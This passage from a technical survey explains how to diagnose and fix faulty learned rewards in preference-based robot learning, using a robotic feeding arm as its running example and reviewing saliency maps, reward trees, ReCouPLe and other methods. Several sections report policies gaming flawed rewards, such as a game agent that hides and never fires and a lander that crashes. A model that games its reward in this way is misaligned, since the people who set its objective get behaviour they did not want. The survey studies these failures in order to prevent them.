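The good policy's true return was 3,447. Learned rewards have different scales, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The scores show that the reward improved when the number of pairs rose from 7,140 to 52,326, and that the robot ran worse because training failed. Someone who watched only the robot would wrongly conclude that the extra pairs had damaged the reward.

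A policy can also behave well for the wrong reason. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, call this silent misalignment. They taught a simulated cart to balance a pole while staying on a track. In the recordings used to learn the reward, the pole nearly always fell long before the cart could leave the track, so the learned reward depended almost entirely on the pole's angle. The policy still earned the full 200 points from the usual starting position. When the cart started at the edge of the track, the policy earned about 8 points, while one trained on the true reward earned 172. It is therefore worth testing a policy from unusual starting positions even when it seems to work.

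| Symptom | Test | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour that scores lower than what the user prefers | Train again with other seeds and settings | Leave the reward alone |
| Bad behaviour that scores higher | Find which inputs earn it the reward | Separate features that occurred together, or ask about the bad behaviour |
| Good and bad behaviour that score the same | Check whether the inputs differ at all | Add the missing feature |
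| Good behaviour that fails in a new scene | Start the robot in unusual positions | Compare bites in new scenes, or ask for reasons |
| Behaviour that suits one food but not another | Repeat the same comparison with both foods | Let the situation change how much a feature matters |

After each correction, the engineer should retrain the policy and repeat the score test, since closing one loophole can expose another.

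### Saliency maps

A gradient saliency map shows which inputs a neural network is rewarding. Tien and colleagues made theirs as follows.

1. Run the trained policy once and record every input at every step.
2. Pass the recording through the reward network.
3. Keep the network's weights fixed, and calculate how much the reward would change if each input rose slightly at each step.
4. Plot these gradients in a grid, with a row for each input and a column for each step.
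5. Plot how much each input varied during the recording.

The last plot matters because an input's effect depends on both its gradient and how far the input moves. An input with a gradient of 0.02 that changes by 100 units adds 2 points, while one with a gradient of 0.5 that changes by 1 unit adds half a point. This is how joint speed, despite its small gradient, came to dominate the spinning arm's reward. The arm's map also showed that the network gave the wrong sign to some inputs that belonged in the reward. It rewarded torque at one joint, which it should have penalised, and a growing gap to the target along one axis.

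It helps to write down the expected sign of each reward gradient before looking at the actual gradients. For a robot arm that feeds someone, the gradient with respect to spilled food should be negative everywhere, while the gradient with respect to the spoon's position should change sign at the mouth.

The map covers only the situations in the recording, and it is hard to read when the inputs are pixels. It also shows harmless shaping. For example, a bonus for moving the spoon closer to the mouth gives the spoon's current and previous positions opposite gradients, and an engineer who looked at only one gradient could mistake it for a fault.

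### Rewards shaped like trees

An engineer can fit a reward that people can read, such as a decision tree, instead of inspecting a network afterwards. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the current state, for example whether the spoon is within 5 centimetres of the mouth. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which has a fixed reward.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) fits such trees to preferences. The program estimates a total score for each trajectory from these preferences and divides it evenly among the trajectory's steps. Each leaf's reward is the average score of the steps that fall into it. The program adds questions to the tree where they best separate high-scoring steps from low-scoring ones, then removes the questions that don't help enough.

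Each task took about 600 answers, or roughly an hour of human time. With answers pooled from 62 people, the simulated car in one of the four tasks sometimes drove to its goal and sometimes ignored it. The cause was visible in the tree. Its first two questions sensibly rewarded being near the goal, but later ones penalised leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on the right, and the tree rewarded staying in the corridor because successful cars usually stayed there.

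People can also use a tree to trace a mistake to the answers that caused it. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) used a synthetic user to compare simulated flights. One tree with 17 leaves correctly learned to penalise flying below an altitude of 50. The researchers traced this to 49 comparisons, in all of which the user preferred the flight that stayed higher. They also found a leaf whose reward came from a single time step, and saw that the tree had not learned the ideal distance from another aircraft, which was 20. The tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3.

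Rewards learned as trees were easier to read than neural networks but led to worse performance. The researchers measured the performance lost with each learned reward as a share of the gap between a policy with the true reward and a random one. Across three flying tasks, the loss was typically 12%, 4% and 5% for the better kind of tree, and at most 1.4% for neural networks.

Kalra and Brown's trees can work from images because each question gives a probability of going left or right, which ordinary gradient training can adjust. On the video game Beam Rider, their tree gave high rewards to moments when the player was about to hit an enemy ship, but none to the yellow flash when the ship exploded. Losing a life also causes a yellow flash. Policies trained on the reward hid at one side of the screen and never fired. A neural network's reward led to the same behaviour, but only the tree let the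 researchers diagnose the fault in advance.

Even so, their deeper trees were hard to read. On the video games, the trees did best when all their leaves were averaged, which makes it impossible to trace a reward to a few decisions, and the network still typically scored higher. In all three studies, the researchers knew the true reward when they read the trees. An engineer who has only a user's answers might miss the errors they found.

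For a feeding arm with a handful of features, a tree is a reasonable choice. If its highest-reward leaf covers every spoon position from 3 centimetres in front of the mouth onwards, with no limit at the back, the missing limit is easy to see. The leaf's reward is also constant, so the robot would gain nothing by pushing further past the mouth, unlike with the neural network.

### Separating features that always occurred together

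If two features always occurred together in the data, the engineer can record behaviour that has one without the other, such as slow bites with a tilted spoon, and ask the user to compare it with other behaviour. If the engineer uses those comparisons to train the reward, testing it requires new ones.

Sometimes the recordings are fixed, and the program can only choose among them. Chen and colleagues built six small grid-world tasks for this situation. In some, a robot carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the robot moves and calms when the robot stops, so a reward for still water fits the successful recordings just as well as a reward for reaching the goal does. In others, the goal is in its usual place 90% of the time during training and can be anywhere during testing.

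If one recording in ten breaks the pattern, only 19% of random pairs contain such a recording. Chen and colleagues' method, IMPEC, searches for recordings whose place in a ranking would provide the most information about the reward. The user places each one in an ordered list, which gives a comparison between that recording and every other one on the list.

On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's policies earned an average true return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for standard preference learning. The difference came mainly from how often the reward settled on the wrong goal across five random seeds. The evidence is modest, with p-values of up to 0.1, and every method failed on one of the six tasks. Choosing pairs by information gain or volume removal often did no better than the standard method. IMPEC may be sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer can misrank a recording relative to many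 others. If every recording follows the pattern, no selection method can find a counterexample.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot look for gaps in what it has learned from demonstrations. A feature varies less from one demonstration to the next when the person controls it carefully than when they neglect it. The robot names the features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this recovered the reward better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* uses this variation when learning from comparisons, both to set the program's starting beliefs and to direct the user's attention.

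Wide variation can also mean the user doesn't care about the feature, so the robot still has to ask. The signal would probably also miss the slow, level spoon, because if every demonstration is both slow and level, neither feature varies and both look well taught.

### Asking about what the policy does

A policy that exploits an error produces recordings that the training data lacked. Bewley and Lecue tested this with one person, who judged a robot's behaviour as it learned. At first they stopped collecting the person's answers after 100 attempts. In a maze with food at the end, the reward tree's highest-reward leaf extended beyond the food, and the robot sometimes stopped short of it. In a moon-landing task, the tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the lander crashed.

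They then spread the same number of answers over more of the training. The best leaf shrank to fit inside the food area, and the landing reward began to penalise fast descents. Both policies did almost as well as policies trained on each task's hand-written reward. These results are encouraging, but they come from one person and one run of each version.

Tien and colleagues tried 50 rounds of new questions, but these did not fix the problem in their robots. They used neural networks and more complicated tasks, and nobody has tested which difference mattered. For a feeding arm, it seems sensible to save some of the user's answers for late in training and use the score test to check that they worked. Penalising the policy for leaving familiar situations is not a safe substitute, because Tien and colleagues' robot learned to exploit the penalty too.

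The new answers don't have to produce a whole new reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps a faulty hand-written reward and uses preferences to learn a correction:

$$r_{\text{new}}(s,a,s')=r_{\text{old}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s')$$

The correction $g$ may need to change the reward for only a few kinds of step. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, learning the correction took substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. For a feeding arm, an engineer could start with a simple reward for delivering food and use the user's answers to correct it.

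### Removing and adding inputs

Removing an input works when it can't matter to the user but the reward depends on it. This fixed the spinning arm but not the feeding robot. Removing the irrelevant inputs increased the feeding policy's departure from the training data, from 4.7 to 7.0 by Tien and colleagues' measure.

An instruction can help identify which inputs to remove from a learned reward. *Masked IRL* (2025) masks the inputs that the instruction makes irrelevant. Its simulated users taught a robot with demonstrations and cared about up to five things, including a mug's angle and the robot's distance from their face. Giving the instruction to the reward network as another input was not enough, because the network could still rely on coincidences in the demonstrations.

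If good and bad behaviour give the reward function nearly identical inputs, the engineer has to add an input that distinguishes them, such as a sensor for fallen food. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses the user's spoken or written corrections to determine which features the reward should contain, and demonstrations to determine how much each one counts. A user who says "you're dripping on my shirt" can supply a feature that the engineer forgot, provided the robot can measure it.

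### Asking for reasons

When a comparison doesn't show why the user preferred one option, the user may be able to explain. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method for learning a reward in which the user's stated reason accounts for the choice.

1. A language model turns the task description into a list of numbers, $\theta$, and the stated reason into another, $\psi$. Training doesn't change either of them.
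2. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of the same length, $\phi$. The trajectory's reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$.
3. The program splits $\phi$ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp=\phi-\phi_\parallel$$

4. Multiplying each part by $\theta$ splits the reward in the same way, into $r_\parallel$ and $r_\perp$.
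5. Training fits the Bradley-Terry model to the user's choice using $r_\parallel$ alone, and penalises any difference in $r_\perp$ between the two trajectories.

Suppose the user prefers a slow, level bite "because the spoon stayed level". For simplicity, let each list have only two numbers, one for levelness and one for slowness, although real lists have hundreds without neat meanings. Let $\psi=(1,0)$ and $\theta=(0.8,0.6)$, and let the network represent the chosen bite as $(2,1)$ and the other as $(1,0)$. The chosen bite leads by 1.4 points, 0.8 from levelness and 0.6 from slowness. Training an ordinary reward model could increase either lead to fit the choice. ReCouPLe gives the choice a probability of $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$ and adds a penalty proportional to $0.6^2=0.36$, so training increases the lead in levelness and shrinks the lead in slowness.

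Another term stops $r_\parallel$ from accounting for the entire reward. A looser variant allows differences in $r_\perp$ but encourages the difference in $r_\parallel$ to be larger.

The split fails if $\psi$ and $\theta$ are at right angles, because $r_\parallel$ is then always zero and the reason can't explain anything. How well the method works may therefore depend on whether the language model links the reason to the task description. In the main test the link was obvious, since the description mentioned "the larger cube" and the reason was that "the cube is larger".

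In that test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours and measured how often each reward scored the right trajectory higher. The inputs were each cube's size, colour and position, not images.

| Training | Pick | Place |
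|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, reasons as a separate score to predict | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict variant | 82% | 94% |
| ReCouPLe, strict variant, reasons for a quarter of pairs | 78% | 94% |

ReCouPLe also had the advantage of training on both tasks, in which the colours were reversed, so the rise from 60% to 82% is the fairest measure of how much the reasons improved accuracy on picking. Removing the penalty on the rest of the reward lowered average accuracy with swapped colours from 87% to 73%. Using 16 different wordings of the reason did no harm and raised accuracy on picking to 87%.

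With images as input, the standard model trained on picking alone scored 17% after the swap, far worse than guessing, so it was relying on colour. The strict variant scored 71% when trained on two tasks and 96% when trained on four.

It did not always score highest. In the four-task test without images, it scored 86% on pulling a cube, compared with 91% for training on all four tasks without reasons. The looser variant hardly helped with picking in the two-task test, where it scored 63%. Hwang and colleagues recommend this variant when people have many different reasons for their choices, which seems more likely with a meal than with a pair of cubes.

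The experiments used synthetic labels and reasons in simulation. In the cube tests, the program always gave the true reason for its preference, but real users may give a secondary reason or one that only sounds sensible. Still, if reasons for a quarter of the comparisons work nearly as well as a full set, a feeding arm could ask "why?" for only a few of them.

### Preferences that depend on the situation

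A reward can have the right features and still fail because their importance changes. A tilted spoon matters a great deal with soup and very little with sticky rice. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, handle this with calibrated features. A small network takes a feature's value along with the rest of the state, and outputs an adjusted value. The reward is a weighted sum of the adjusted values:

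$$R(s)=\sum_i \theta_i\,\phi'_i\big(\phi_i(s),\,s\big)$$

For rice, the adjusted value could be the same at every angle, so the robot would get no extra reward for keeping the spoon level. The weight $\theta_i$ still describes how much the user cares about spills compared with speed.

To train the network for tilt, the program shows the user two situations, and the user picks the one that better matches their wishes about tilt or marks the two as equal. The program then uses ordinary comparisons to set the weights. The engineer can reuse the adjusted feature when the user's other priorities change.

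The researchers tested this in three simulated settings where a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil near a hot stove and a laptop or person. A synthetic user answered the same number of preparatory questions for each method, 100 when one feature depended on the situation. With 5 to 10 ordinary comparisons after that, calibrated features predicted preferences up to 15% more accurately than the best alternative. The lead narrowed when all three features depended on the situation. The networks also sometimes failed to learn that a feature had stopped mattering, for example when the cup was empty.

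Twelve people then taught the system how a utensil's sharpness and a stove's heat should affect the robot's distance. Viewing the results on a screen rather than on a moving robot, they rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the original ones. Asking more than 50 questions per feature brought little improvement. Six people wanted much the same thing from the robot near a person, and the other six described five variations. This variation supports having each user teach such features, but each session took 70 to 90 minutes and 250 questions, which many users of a feeding arm could not manage.

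### Editing the scene instead of the motion

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, the push also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, the length of its path and its posture, and any of these could be the reason for the push. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person move objects until the motion is acceptable. If moving the laptop solves the problem, the laptop must have been the cause. The person makes these edits in extended reality, where they can also change an object's properties, such as by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

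In simulation, the researchers placed a cup beside a laptop that the robot had to avoid. When they corrected the robot's motion, none of the models learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. When they moved the laptop, a model with hand-built descriptions of how the robot's hand relates to each object learned a close match to the true preference. Two models that learned these relations themselves avoided too wide an area. These two models did better in another test, in which the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

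The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study. In feeding, scene edits could show that an arm is in the way only because a companion sits opposite. Someone who can't move objects by hand would need to make the edits by voice or with help.

### What the user has to know

Separating features, asking about the policy's behaviour and learning a correction from preferences all use ordinary comparisons. The user only has to recognise what they like, so these remedies can work even when the user has no idea what went wrong. Removing or adding an input requires the engineer to know what went wrong, and saliency maps and trees help the engineer find out.

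ReCouPLe requires the user to state the reason for their choice, and calibrated features require someone to name the feature that depends on the situation. Scene edits require less of the user, who can move one object after another until the motion looks right. Merker and colleagues' robot names the suspected feature itself, so the user only has to demonstrate what they want.

A wrong explanation could do more harm than no explanation, since ReCouPLe trains the reward to rely on the reason the user gives. A user who says they chose a bite because it was slow may actually have chosen it because the spoon was level. Before training on the reason, the engineer can check it by asking the user to choose between a slow bite with a tilted spoon and a fast bite with a level one.
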